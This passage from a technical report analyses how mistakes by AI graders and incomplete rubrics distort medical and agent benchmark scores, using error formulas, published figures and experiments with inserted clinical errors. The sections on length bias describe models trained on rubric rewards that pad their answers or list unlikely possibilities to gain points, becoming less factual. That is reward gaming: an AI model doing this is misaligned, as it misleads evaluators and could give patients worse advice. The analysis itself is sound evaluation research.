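P is the sum of the positive weights, and N is the total size of the penalties. In the example, the measured score is 0.12 + 0.7 × the true score. A model with a true score of 0 would get 0.12, and a flawless one would get 0.82. The ranking stays correct, but every gap between models shrinks to 70% of its true size. If the noise in the scores stays the same, a benchmark needs about twice as many conversations to tell the same two models apart.

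The factor a + b − 1 is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a meta-evaluation that reports balanced accuracy shows how much the gaps between scores shrink, but not how high the scores will be. In Ren's comparison, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 had the same balanced accuracy, but given their error rates, Model X would score 0.43 with gpt-oss-120b as the grader and 0.35 with GPT-5.

### A false "met" can help or hurt

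A false "met" adds points on a positive criterion and subtracts them on a penalty, so the net effect of a grader that marks criteria "met" too readily depends on the rubric. When the penalties outweigh the positive points, a model with a true score of 0 ends up below 0.

Suppose a lenient grader wrongly credits ten positive criteria and overlooks ten faults that carry penalties. A count of its mistakes would show ten false "met" and ten false "not met" verdicts, which looks balanced, although all twenty raised the score. Mistakes on penalties have to be counted separately, or at least marked by whether they raised or lowered the score.

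### When mistakes reverse a ranking

Grading mistakes can change the order of two models if the error rates differ between them. Suppose that, on a rubric without penalties, Model X has a true score of 0.70 and Model Y has a true score of 0.65. With the same error rates as before, the grader gives X 0.69 and Y 0.655. But if Y writes long, confident answers that lead the grader to credit 35% of the criteria they fail, instead of 20%, Y scores 0.71 and ranks above X.

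If the false "met" rate is higher by d for Y, the weaker model, Y's score rises by d × (1 − t). Y moves ahead when this increase exceeds the observed gap of 0.035, which happens here if d is more than 10 percentage points. At exactly 10 points, the models tie.

Error rates can also differ between criteria. A model's true performance on criterion k enters the observed score as w_k × (a_k + b_k − 1) × t_k, so unreliable grading shrinks the gaps between models just as a smaller point weight would. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for a fact and 10 for a reassuring tone, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95 on the fact and 0.65 on the tone. The two criteria then separate models as if they were worth 9 and 3 points.

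| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, fact | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| True rate, tone | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| True score | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Observed score | 0.56 | 0.605 |

X is better by the expert's weights, but Y scores higher because X's advantage is in tone, which the grader can hardly judge. In effect, facts count three times as much as tone in the score, although no one chose that ratio.

Real graders vary this much between criteria. On iOSWorld, a benchmark of simulated iPhone apps, Jang and colleagues found that their grader never disagreed with people on 27 criteria about tapping or selecting something, but disagreed 15.1% of the time on 166 criteria about reporting an answer.

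A grader can agree with human markers on most verdicts and still be wrong about one criterion most of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade college chemistry answers, and it matched the human markers on 81% of verdicts. But it matched them on only 5 of 32 verdicts for a criterion that gives one point for partially explaining how potential energy relates to ionization energy. A separate criterion gives two points for the full explanation, and the grader tended to award the partial credit where the markers had not. If all 27 mistakes were undeserved points, they raised the average mark on the question by about 0.8 out of about 8.

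### Equal macro-F1, unequal damage

Macro-F1 doesn't take points into account, so a false "met" has the same effect on it whether the criterion is worth 10 points or 2. In the rubric with criteria worth 10, 5, 3 and 2 points, a false "met" on the 10-point criterion adds 0.50 to the score, while one on the 2-point criterion adds 0.10.

For example, suppose three graders each mark 100 responses on four criteria, and half of the responses truly meet each criterion. Each grader makes 20 mistakes in its 400 verdicts.

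| Mistakes | Macro-F1 | Error in the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 false "met" on the 10-point criterion | 0.95 | +0.10 |
| 20 false "met" on the 2-point criterion | 0.95 | +0.02 |
| 10 false "met" and 10 false "not met" on the 10-point criterion | 0.95 | 0 |

The third grader gets the average exactly right, but its scores for 20 of the 100 responses are off by 0.50. This grader would be suitable for a leaderboard but poor for choosing the better of two responses.

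### Random mistakes average out, leniency doesn't

The error in one response's score is the sum of w_k × e_k, divided by the positive points. Here e_k is +1 for a false "met", −1 for a false "not met" and 0 for a correct verdict. If the mistakes on different criteria are independent and each e_k has variance σ², the error in the score of a rubric without penalties has variance

σ² × (sum of w_k²) / (sum of w_k)² = σ² / K_eff

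where K_eff = (sum of w_k)² / (sum of w_k²) is the effective number of criteria. It is the number of equally weighted criteria that would average out the mistakes equally well. For weights of 10, 5, 3 and 2 it is 400/138, or 2.9 instead of 4. A rubric with one 10-point criterion and nine 1-point criteria has only 3.3 effective criteria out of ten.

K_eff also equals the number of criteria times r², where r is the correlation between weighted and unweighted totals when the criteria are uncorrelated. Random grading mistakes therefore distort scores most in the rubrics where weights matter most.

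Penalties make this worse because they add possible errors without adding positive points. Including the 8-point penalty raises the sum of squares to 202 but leaves the numerator at 400. The five verdicts then average out mistakes no better than two equally weighted verdicts would.

With a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and t = 0.5, each e_k has a mean of +0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.38. For a single response scored on the four positive criteria, the error in the score has a standard deviation of 0.38/√2.9, or 0.23. Averaging over 5,000 similar conversations reduces this standard deviation to 0.003. The mean error stays at +0.05 however many conversations are averaged, because it comes from the grader's leniency.

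Assuming that grading mistakes are independent is optimistic, because a grader that misreads a response is likely to get several criteria wrong together. If the mistakes have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the effective number of criteria drops from 2.9 to 2.1.

Random mistakes can also inflate the average score if the program clips each response's score at zero. Suppose a response's true score is 0 and the grader is off by 0.2, equally often in each direction. Clipping raises the scores of −0.2 to 0 but leaves the scores of 0.2 unchanged, so the average is 0.1 too high. HealthBench avoids this by clipping only the final mean, but Autorubric, the grading software by Rao and Callison-Burch, clips every response's score.

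### Two graders with similar F1 scores

Jang and colleagues tested two ways of grading runs on iOSWorld. One grader saw the whole run at once. The other looked at each screenshot separately, and a criterion counted as met if any screenshot seemed to show it. Four people also marked 1,094 criteria across 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged 67% of them met.

The table combines the published figures with rates calculated from them.

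| | Whole run | Screen by screen |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for "met" | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| False "met" verdicts | 79 | 188 |
| False "not met" verdicts | 69 | about 20 |
| Sensitivity | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Specificity | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Gaps between models shrink to | 69% | 45% |

The two graders' F1 scores differ by only 0.03, but the screen-by-screen grader gave an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from the human markers, while the whole-run grader's mistakes nearly cancelled out. Macro-F1, recalculated from the counts, separates the graders more clearly (0.85 and 0.75) but doesn't show whether the mistakes of the grader with 0.75 raise or lower the score.

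The error formula describes the lenient grader well, predicting an average of 0.52 + 0.45 × 0.67, or 0.82. Jang and colleagues rejected that grader and used the other, whose error rates are close to the 0.9 and 0.8 in the example above. Even the better grader was off by an average of 0.10 on individual runs. These scores are unweighted, so they can't show whether the mistakes fell on important criteria.

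A larger model isn't necessarily a better calibrated grader. In judging whether each of the 128 runs had succeeded, GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 27 and wrongly passed one. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini agreed with people much more often.

### Consistency is not accuracy

Grading each response several times and taking the majority verdict removes only the mistakes that vary from run to run, which seem to be rare. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 responses five times for *SWE Atlas*, their benchmark of coding agents. It gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the criteria, and the macro-F1 between runs was 0.992.

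On a separate set of 200 verdicts, Opus's macro-F1 against human markers was 0.94, while two other models reached 0.89 and 0.92. Most of Opus's disagreements with people would therefore recur on every run. Averaging over different graders might help more than rerunning the same one, since three newer models agreed with one another less closely (0.87 to 0.92), but it can't remove mistakes they share. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to keep to one version of the grader and compare only scores from that version.

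In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), four graders scored 792 attempts by AI agents to analyse tissue data. On average, two graders' scores had a correlation of 0.93 and differed by 6.2 percentage points. The four scores for a given attempt had a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Scores varied more, by 8.7 points, when the same agent repeated the same task, so the choice of grader mattered less than chance differences between an agent's attempts.

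A correlation does not measure leniency, because adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged. The 6.2-point difference does include differences in leniency between the four graders, but not any leniency they all share. The scores also correlated only weakly with success on the task itself (0.24). This is little evidence about the accuracy of the verdicts, since the rubric can be a poor guide to the final result even when a grader checks every criterion correctly. Diks and colleagues use the scores to diagnose failures and base the ranking on an exact check of the agent's conclusion.

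### Do graders agree more on the heavy criteria?

If mistakes occurred mostly on minor criteria, macro-F1 would overstate the damage to the weighted score. Rao and Callison-Burch provide one of the few breakdowns by weight. They compared two graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on reports by three research agents. The reports answered questions from ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions about AI research and 931 criteria worth 1, 2 or 3 points each.

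| Points | Verdict pairs | Graders agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1, nice to have | 990 | 74.2% |
| 2, supporting | 1,422 | 80.9% |
| 3, core finding | 381 | 80.8% |

The graders agree less on the minor criteria, but the effect on the score is small. They disagree on 21.5% of verdicts, or 20.5% when each verdict is weighted by its points. The two rates can't differ much when weights only range from 1 to 3. They could differ more on HealthBench, where weights range from −10 to +10, but nobody seems to have published the same table for it.

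The direction of the disagreements matters far more. In 452 of the 600, Gemini's verdict was "met" and Sonnet's was "not met", so Gemini's scores were higher for all three agents.

| Agent | Score from Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | +0.118 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | +0.151 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | +0.039 |

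Both graders rank the agents in the same order, but the gaps between the scores differ. Switching from one grader to the other raises OpenAI's lead over Grok from 0.041 to 0.153 and lowers Gemini's lead over OpenAI from 0.072 to 0.039. If each grader had the same error rates for every agent, both gaps would change by the same factor. At least one grader's error rates must therefore differ between agents, although chance accounts for some of the mismatch. People didn't grade these reports, so we can't tell from these scores which grader is more accurate.

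The results illustrate how averaging helps. The two graders ranked the three agents in the same order on only 15 of 65 individual questions, but their rankings over all the questions matched.

### Measuring the error in the total directly

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research institute RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared the total scores that five models from 2024 and 2025 gave to four sets of responses with the scores experts gave. They measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's score and the experts', as a share of the scale.

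Their "list of items" method is the closest to HealthBench's. The model marks each item 0 or 1 in a separate request, and a program adds up the marks. In the "single rubric" method, the model gives one score for the whole response. The table shows the errors on 48 biology answers, each with 1 to 22 items.

| Grader | One score for the whole answer | Item by item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
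| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |

Item-by-item grading helped the three smaller models, especially Haiku, and slightly hurt the two larger ones, though most of these differences are within the margin of error. On a second dataset, where agents had to order DNA sequences, item-by-item grading was worse for all five models. Dev and colleagues recommend the single score as the default. That is reasonable for getting an accurate total from those models, but a single score doesn't show which criteria a response failed, and current graders may behave differently.

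If scores for single answers are off by about 0.14 on average, the average score over 48 answers would typically be off by about 0.025 if the mistakes are random, but by the full 0.14 if they all go in the same direction. A mean absolute error should therefore be reported with the average signed error, in which opposite mistakes cancel.

### Correcting a score with a labelled sample

When the error rates are known, the formula also works backwards:

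true = (observed − (1 − b) × (P − N)/P) / (a + b − 1)

Correcting Model Y's observed score of 0.666 gives (0.666 − 0.12)/0.7 = 0.78, its true score. An evaluator would estimate a and b by having experts check a sample of verdicts.

This correction works only if the error rates in the sample also apply to the model and criteria being scored. For the weighted formula, those rates must also be the same for every criterion, or at least unrelated to the weights. Dividing by 0.7 makes the margin of error 1.4 times as large, and for the screen-by-screen grader on iOSWorld the factor would be 2.2. The correction also can't fix a reversed ranking, because it applies the same linear formula to every model. In the earlier example, Y's persuasive answers scored 0.71 against 0.69 for X. After correction with the usual error rates, Y has 0.725 and X has 0.70, so the wrong model is still ahead.

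A safer method skips the error rates. Experts grade the full rubric for a random sample of one model's responses, and the evaluator adds the average difference between the experts' scores and the grader's to the model's overall result:

corrected = grader's average on all responses + average of (expert score − grader's score) in the sample

This works even if the grader is lenient on some criteria and strict on others, or treats each model differently, provided that every model gets its own sample. The drawback is that it takes up the experts' time. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, a sample of 100 responses gives the correction a standard error of about 0.02. HealthBench has 9.7 criteria per conversation on average, so the experts would need to give nearly a thousand verdicts for each model.

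Experts could mark just one criterion per sampled conversation, picked at random with probability proportional to the absolute value of its points. In the rubric with 20 positive points and an 8-point penalty, the penalty would have an 8 in 28 chance of being picked. A wrong verdict then counts as an error of 28/20, or 1.4, positive if it raised the score and negative if it lowered it, and a correct verdict counts as zero. Over many conversations, the average of these values equals the average error in the score, though each one is a much noisier measurement than a fully graded response.

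Both corrections rely on the experts' verdicts being correct. Physicians disagree on more than a fifth of HealthBench's marked cases, and where they disagree, the corrected score estimates what those particular physicians would have given.

### Giving uncertain verdicts less weight

Another approach leaves grading mistakes uncorrected but tries to reduce their effect on the score. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes conformal weighting, which gives a criterion less weight when the grader seems unsure about it.

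The grader answers the same yes-or-no question six times, each time with a differently worded prompt, and the majority answer becomes the verdict. The share of "met" answers, v, indicates how sure the grader is. A verdict from a 6-to-0 vote is more stable than one from a 4-to-2 vote.

To turn this into a weight, the method uses about 2,000 criteria with known correct verdicts. For each one it calculates the distance s between v and the correct verdict, which is 0 if all six answers were right and 1 if all were wrong. A new verdict's distance is measured from its own majority, so a 4 to 2 vote has a distance of 1/3. Its raw weight is

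(1 + number of known cases with a distance at least as large) / (1 + number of known cases)

If 149 of 999 known cases have a distance of 1/3 or more, a 4 to 2 verdict gets a raw weight of 150/1,000, or 0.15. A unanimous verdict always gets a raw weight of 1, because every known case has a distance of at least 0. The method then divides each raw weight by their sum.

The guarantee is that the probability that a verdict is correct and has a raw weight of α or less is at most α. For example, at most 5% of verdicts are both correct and given a raw weight of 0.05 or less. The guarantee holds if the known cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they could have come from the same source in any order. Known cases from general chats may not be exchangeable with a new case from emergency medicine, and Pan and colleagues note that the condition can also fail in training, when the model's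 responses keep changing.

Across five sets of paired responses and three graders, the method picked the preferred response 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points more often than equal weights did. In most cases, taking the majority of the six answers without changing the weights produced only a small part of this gain. Some of the rest may come from breaking ties, as in the reward-gain study.

The method has drawbacks for HealthBench. Its guarantee covers only correct verdicts, so a unanimous wrong verdict keeps its full weight and a grader's leniency can go uncorrected. The weights also differ between responses to the same question. Suppose four criteria are worth equal points, and a response meets three by unanimous vote and fails the fourth. If the vote on the fourth is also unanimous, the score is 3/4, or 0.75. If that vote is 4 to 2, the fourth criterion's weight falls to 0.15 and the score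 is 3/3.15, or 0.95.

The third drawback is that the weights reflect certainty instead of importance. The most important criterion in a rubric can also be one of the hardest to judge, such as whether an answer should have sent someone to hospital. Multiplying the physician's points by the certainty weight, which Pan and colleagues didn't test, would still give that criterion less influence than the physician intended.

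### What verdicts, weights and totals make it possible to compute

| Available records | What one can compute | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's and experts' verdicts on scattered criteria | Sensitivity, specificity, macro-F1 | How many points the mistakes cost |
| Weights | Lowest and highest possible score, effective number of criteria, largest effect of one mistake | How often mistakes happen |
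| Grader's and experts' total scores | Leniency, mean absolute error, agreement on the ranking | Which verdicts were wrong |
| Grader's verdicts on full rubrics, with weights | The grader's score under any set of weights | Whether the verdicts are right |
| Both sets of verdicts on full rubrics, with weights | All of the above, plus the points lost or gained on each criterion | Who is right when experts disagree |

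To work out how far a score is off, an evaluator needs to match each wrong verdict to its weight. Suppose the weights are 10, 5, 3 and 2, and the evaluator knows that one of the four verdicts was wrong but not which one. The score could be too high or too low by as little as 0.10 or as much as 0.50.

A total score can be correct even when most of the verdicts behind it are wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a grader using a four-criterion rubric wrongly marks the 5-point criterion as met and the 3-point and 2-point criteria as not met. The total is still correct, but three of the four verdicts are wrong, and a developer who used them to improve the model would work on the wrong problems.

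HealthBench's physician file supports only the calculations in the first row. To test the aggregate score, a new file would need physicians' verdicts on every criterion of each sampled response, including the penalties, along with each criterion's signed point weight. It should also list the model that wrote each response and include models with close leaderboard scores, because leniency does the most harm when it differs between such models. A second physician should mark the same responses so the evaluator can compare the grader's error in points with the difference between the two physicians' scores.

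Detecting a smaller difference in leniency requires a larger file of this kind. If the score errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, finding a difference of 0.03 between two models takes about 360 responses from each. With two physicians per response, this requires roughly 14,000 verdicts, less than a quarter of the number OpenAI has already collected.

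## Can a response score well and still be poor?

A response with a dangerous mistake can earn a high score even if the grader gets every verdict right. The score changes only when a verdict changes, so a mistake that affects no verdict doesn't lower it, however serious.

Suppose the answer about insulin also told the woman to take 1.5 grams of glucose when her blood sugar is low, although the usual amount is 15 grams. It would still meet every positive criterion and earn all 22 points. Only the penalty for made-up clinical information could lower its score, and only if the grader knew the right amount.

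### One error in an otherwise unchanged answer

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often errors escape in this way by inserting single clinical errors into answers by OpenAI's o3 model. The questions came from HealthBench (a sample of 500), HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, a benchmark based on real medical cases from the internet.

The researchers used 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. Two models first had to agree that a given answer could contain a type of error. A third model then wrote the error into the answer without using the rubric, and a program limited the size of the edit. For a dosage error, the model could replace at most six tokens, which are words or parts of words. Another model checked that the error was present, could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment, and left the text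 reading naturally. This produced 6,344 pairs of original and edited answers.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. They judged whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and answered yes in 80.3% of reviews. In one pair, the edit replaced ibuprofen and acetaminophen with aspirin in advice about a child's ear infection. Both reviewers considered this harmful, and one cited the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous reaction to aspirin in children. The reviewers saw each error highlighted, so their answers don't measure how easily a clinician would notice the errors.

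Farrow and colleagues then graded both answers in each pair with the benchmark's rubric and usual grader. The last column gives the probability that the original scored higher, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Edited answer scored higher | Chance that the original won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
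| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on every benchmark. Some of the original answers' wins must also be due to chance, because the grader marked the two answers separately and its verdicts can vary. The edited answer won in 11.2% of HealthBench pairs. If random variation favors each answer equally often, this suggests that the original also won by chance in about 11% of pairs, which leaves only about 20% in which the score reflected the error.

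HealthBench Professional probably did worst because its rubrics are short. They average 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench sample, so an error is less likely to affect any of them. When two other models regraded a set of HealthBench pairs, ties were again the most common result, so GPT-4.1 is not the main cause of the ties.

The chance that the original wins doesn't depend on how much the score drops. A clinical error that lowers the score by 0.01 counts as detected, just like one that lowers it by 0.50. The rubrics may therefore be even less sensitive to serious errors than the table suggests.

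### Why dosage errors escape

Results on HealthBench varied widely by type of error. The second column below gives the share of clinical reviews, out of 18 per type, in which the reviewer said the error could change diagnosis or management.

| Type of error | Reviewers said yes | Original scored higher | Tie | Edited answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 100% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
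| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% |
| Omission of a critical step | 94% | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 100% | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% |

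In 436 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs, the error is invented evidence. Reviewers disagreed about whether such errors matter, so the overall result somewhat overstates how many consequential errors the grading misses. But that disagreement can't explain the results for wrong doses and thresholds. Every reviewer considered those errors consequential, yet the originals' advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

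Physicians often write criteria about referring a patient to emergency care, and advice to stay at home contradicts them. But a criterion can catch a wrong dose only if it names the drug and its dose. If it only requires the response to recommend paracetamol, a response that recommends far too much still meets it. Physicians can't anticipate every drug, number and study that a model might mention.

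On HealthBench, the original response had a 0.61 chance of winning with criteria written for the particular question and a 0.54 chance with criteria shared across questions. Adding criteria helps only if they state the fact that an error could change. If a criterion only asks for accuracy in general, the grader has nothing to compare the response with and must rely on its own medical knowledge.

In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues varied the rubrics and graders on 490 pairs of correct and false answers from MedHallu, a dataset of convincing but untrue medical statements. With 12 general criteria, the chance that the correct answer outscored the false one was 0.583 with the small model Qwen3-14B as grader and 0.794 with GPT-4.1. With about 29 criteria per question, most of them naming specific facts, the chance rose to 0.785 for Qwen3-14B and 0.826 for GPT-4.1. Specific criteria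 helped the weaker grader much more because they supplied knowledge it lacked.

This is close to a best case for specific criteria, because the program that wrote them had access to most of the research abstract that the correct answer came from. A simple model that checked whether the abstract supported each answer did almost as well as the rubrics.

The researchers also removed the fact-checking criteria from the rubrics for the hardest pairs. Ties rose from 3.6% to 39%, and the chance that the correct answer won fell from 0.792 to 0.662. Part of this would have happened whichever criteria they removed, because the cut eliminated 79% of each rubric on average. The two answers received different verdicts on 18.5% of the fact-checking criteria, only slightly more than the 15.0% for the other criteria.

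Exam grading provides clearer evidence that a grader needs something to check answers against. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model configurations grade answers to Taiwanese national exam questions. On 12 questions, Lin first removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, where the exam board had published one. Agreement between graders hardly changed (0.880 before and 0.888 after, where 1 is perfect). When Lin also removed the official answers, agreement fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074 on average. Graders could still separate good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but did much worse on questions that required the official answer.

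### Looking for errors that no criterion covers

One remedy is to add criteria for common types of error. When Farrow and colleagues did this on part of HealthBench, the grader detected 90.6% of the invented evidence, 86.4% of unnecessary referrals to urgent care and 61.8% of wrong treatments. However, the grader was told exactly which types of error to look for. It also often marked real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

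The researchers also tried checking facts on the internet. A model split each answer into claims, searched for evidence on each one and judged whether the evidence supported it. In 380 HealthBench pairs whose original and edited answers had the same nonzero score, the model identified the inserted error as a claim 88.7% of the time and flagged 87.5% of those errors as unsupported. It therefore caught about 78% of the errors that the rubrics had missed.

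However, it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. No clinician had verified those answers, so some of the flags may be correct. But even a fairly reliable check will flag many good answers if each answer contains many claims. If each claim has a 4% chance of being wrongly flagged, a completely correct answer with 20 claims has a 56% chance of at least one flag. It makes more sense to have a clinician review the flagged claims before anyone deducts points than to fail every flagged answer automatically.

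Inserted errors show how sensitive a rubric is, but not how often models make such errors on their own. That frequency could differ greatly between models while barely affecting their scores. Suppose Model X gives a wrong dose in 10% of its answers and Model Y in 1%. On HealthBench, a wrong dose lowers the score in about 8% of cases, after subtracting the cases where the edited answer scores higher than the original. Even if each of those errors lowered the answer's score by a quarter, the two models' averages would differ by only about 0.002.

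### Why longer answers score higher

Anything a model adds to an answer is a gamble on the rubric. Suppose a passage has a chance q of meeting a criterion worth w points that the answer would otherwise miss, and a chance r of triggering a penalty of v points. The expected change in the score is

(q × w − r × v) / (sum of the positive weights)

If a passage has a 10% chance of earning 5 points and a 2% chance of losing 8, adding it gains 0.34 points on average. A model that doesn't know what the expert wanted can therefore raise its score by mentioning everything that might be relevant.

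Models seem to lose more HealthBench points by leaving things out than by incurring penalties, although roughly three in ten criteria are penalties. In *Cura 1T*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined the HealthBench failures of Kimi-K2.6, the model they used as the starting point for a medical model. Omissions caused most of the failures, and penalties caused few. Saying more is an obvious way for a model like this to improve its score.

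Training a model on separate rubric verdicts can make its answers longer as well as raise its score. The developers of KMed-31B, a medical model based on Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, compared two ways of turning a rubric into a training reward. One added up separate verdicts on the criteria, and the other had the grader read the whole rubric and give a single rating. With separate verdicts, the model met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, against 72.9% with the single rating, and scored 56.2 out of 100 on HealthBench Hard, against 50.5. However, its answers grew to about twice the length. A likely reason is that separate verdicts reward every additional criterion met, while an overall rating stops rising once the answer seems good enough.

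A study of reward hacking by Mahmoud and colleagues, cited by Farrow and colleagues, found that training on rubric scores can make answers more complete but less factual. If the rubric doesn't cover the new errors, the score reflects only the improvement.

### Subtracting points for length

HealthBench Professional tries to offset this advantage. Its tasks come from 190 physicians and cover consultations, clinical writing and research. OpenAI adjusts each answer's score by

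adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000)

Here s is the weighted score, length is the number of characters in the final answer, and c is 0.0000294. An answer of 4,400 characters loses 2,400 × 0.0000294 = 0.071, or about 7 points out of 100. An answer of 1,000 characters gains about 3 points.

Results from KMed-31B show how much the adjustment can matter. Its developers graded four models without extended reasoning, using GPT-5 mini. For HealthBench Hard, they used a steeper rate of 0.0000784, taken from later OpenAI documentation. The table gives the scores out of 100.

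| Model | Hard, before | Hard, after | Professional, before | Professional, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 | 50.20 | 43.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 62.36 | 59.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 67.94 | 57.76 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 22.95 | 18.50 | 37.92 | 34.17 |

The length adjustment drops KMed-31B from first to third on HealthBench Hard and shrinks its lead over Gemma, the model it came from, from 18.9 to 6.8 points. It also puts GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Professional. KMed-31B's answers on HealthBench Hard averaged about 4,100 characters, while GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged about 1,700. KMed-31B would keep its lead there only if the penalty per 1,000 extra characters were less than about 1.3 points. The steeper rate deducts 7.8 points, and HealthBench Professional's rate deducts 2.9.

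The effect is even larger for the two models from the reward experiment. On HealthBench Hard, the model trained on separate verdicts had an adjusted score of 3.8, compared with 31.9 for the model trained on overall ratings.

However, the extra text in KMed-31B's longer answers evidently included things that physicians had asked for. Before adjustment, KMed-31B scored 45.8 for completeness on HealthBench Hard, compared with 21.4 for Gemma, and 36.2 for context awareness, compared with 9.0. Its accuracy was also higher, though its communication quality was slightly lower. The adjustment reduces the credit for the content physicians wanted as well as for padding.

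A length penalty also does little to discourage guessing. At HealthBench Professional's rate, adding a 300-character passage lowers the score by about 0.009. If the passage could meet a criterion worth a quarter of the score, adding it raises the expected score when the chance of success is above 3.5%, ignoring criteria that subtract points. Many criteria are worth more than a quarter, since each question has only about two. The penalty discourages pure repetition, which can't earn points, but a model can still gain by listing possibilities that probably don't apply.

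### When a shorter answer loses content

In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) object that a linear length penalty may punish useful content. They argue that references, caveats and patient-specific warnings can justify a longer answer, and that clinicians should test whether quality declines steadily with length. They also suggest excluding references and appendices from the character count. They have an interest in a milder penalty, since answers from MDIA, their multi-agent medical AI system, averaged 4,383 characters. But their argument is sound, because a discharge summary and a reply to a simple question about a dose shouldn't have the same target length.

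In a test of a length cap, an instruction to cut wordiness but keep all clinical content reduced MDIA's average answer to 2,789 characters. MDIA's score on HealthBench Professional rose from 0.617 to 0.627 with GPT-5.4 as the grader, but fell from 0.677 to 0.659 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

With GPT-5.4, cutting 1,594 characters reduced the length penalty by 0.047, so the adjusted score should have risen by that much if the answers had kept everything the rubrics rewarded. It rose by only 0.011, which implies that the score before adjustment fell by about 0.036. Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude that the cap preserved the clinical details because the number of answers scoring zero fell from 83 to 80, but other answers could have lost some of their points without changing that count.

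The paper interprets the opposite changes as a disagreement between the graders. But if the Gemini scores don't include the length adjustment, both graders found that the shorter answers met less of the rubrics. The differences are also small relative to the standard error of each score, which is about 0.02.

### Telling coverage from padding

In Lin's exam experiment, longer answers also scored higher, but apparently not because the graders favored length. Among answers to the same question, the typical rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on the grader. The pattern disappeared when Lin compared the models that wrote the answers. Claude Sonnet 5's answers averaged about 520 characters and GPT-5.6 Luna's about 230, yet their average scores were nearly the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. Luna's scores ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 depending on how much reasoning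 it used, while the length of its answers stayed almost the same.

Lin concludes that the graders rewarded the content each question required, and that longer answers to the same question tended to contain more of it. This is plausible, but equal scores don't prove equal quality. Sonnet's answers could have been slightly worse and gained a little from their length, and no human examiner graded them. The exam questions asked for specific content, so extra material had little chance of earning points. HealthBench's rubrics, by contrast, can contain dozens of optional points, and its answers are often ten times as long.

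An experiment could separate the two effects by adding the same amount of text to an answer in three ways: repeating advice already in the answer, adding correct advice that no criterion covers, or adding advice that meets a criterion the original missed. If the grader rewards only coverage, only the third version's score should rise. A higher score for the repetitive version would show that the grader rewards padding. Farrow and colleagues cite a HealthBench study, *RubricRobustness*, in which scores changed sharply when the researchers reversed a sentence's meaning but much less when they added irrelevant text. This suggests that graders give little credit for padding.

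But meeting another criterion doesn't necessarily make an answer better for the patient. A warning about an emergency may be less useful as the fifteenth item in a list than as the first sentence. To test this, clinicians could compare the original answer with the third version without seeing the scores or the rubric. If they often preferred the shorter answer, the criterion would be rewarding information that isn't worth the extra reading. With enough comparisons, OpenAI could also estimate how many points to deduct for an extra 1,000 characters in each type of task, instead of using one rate for all.

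A simpler test for existing models is to give them all the same length limit, such as 2,000 characters. Each model would then have to select what to include, and a model that had scored highest only by mentioning more possibilities would lose its advantage.
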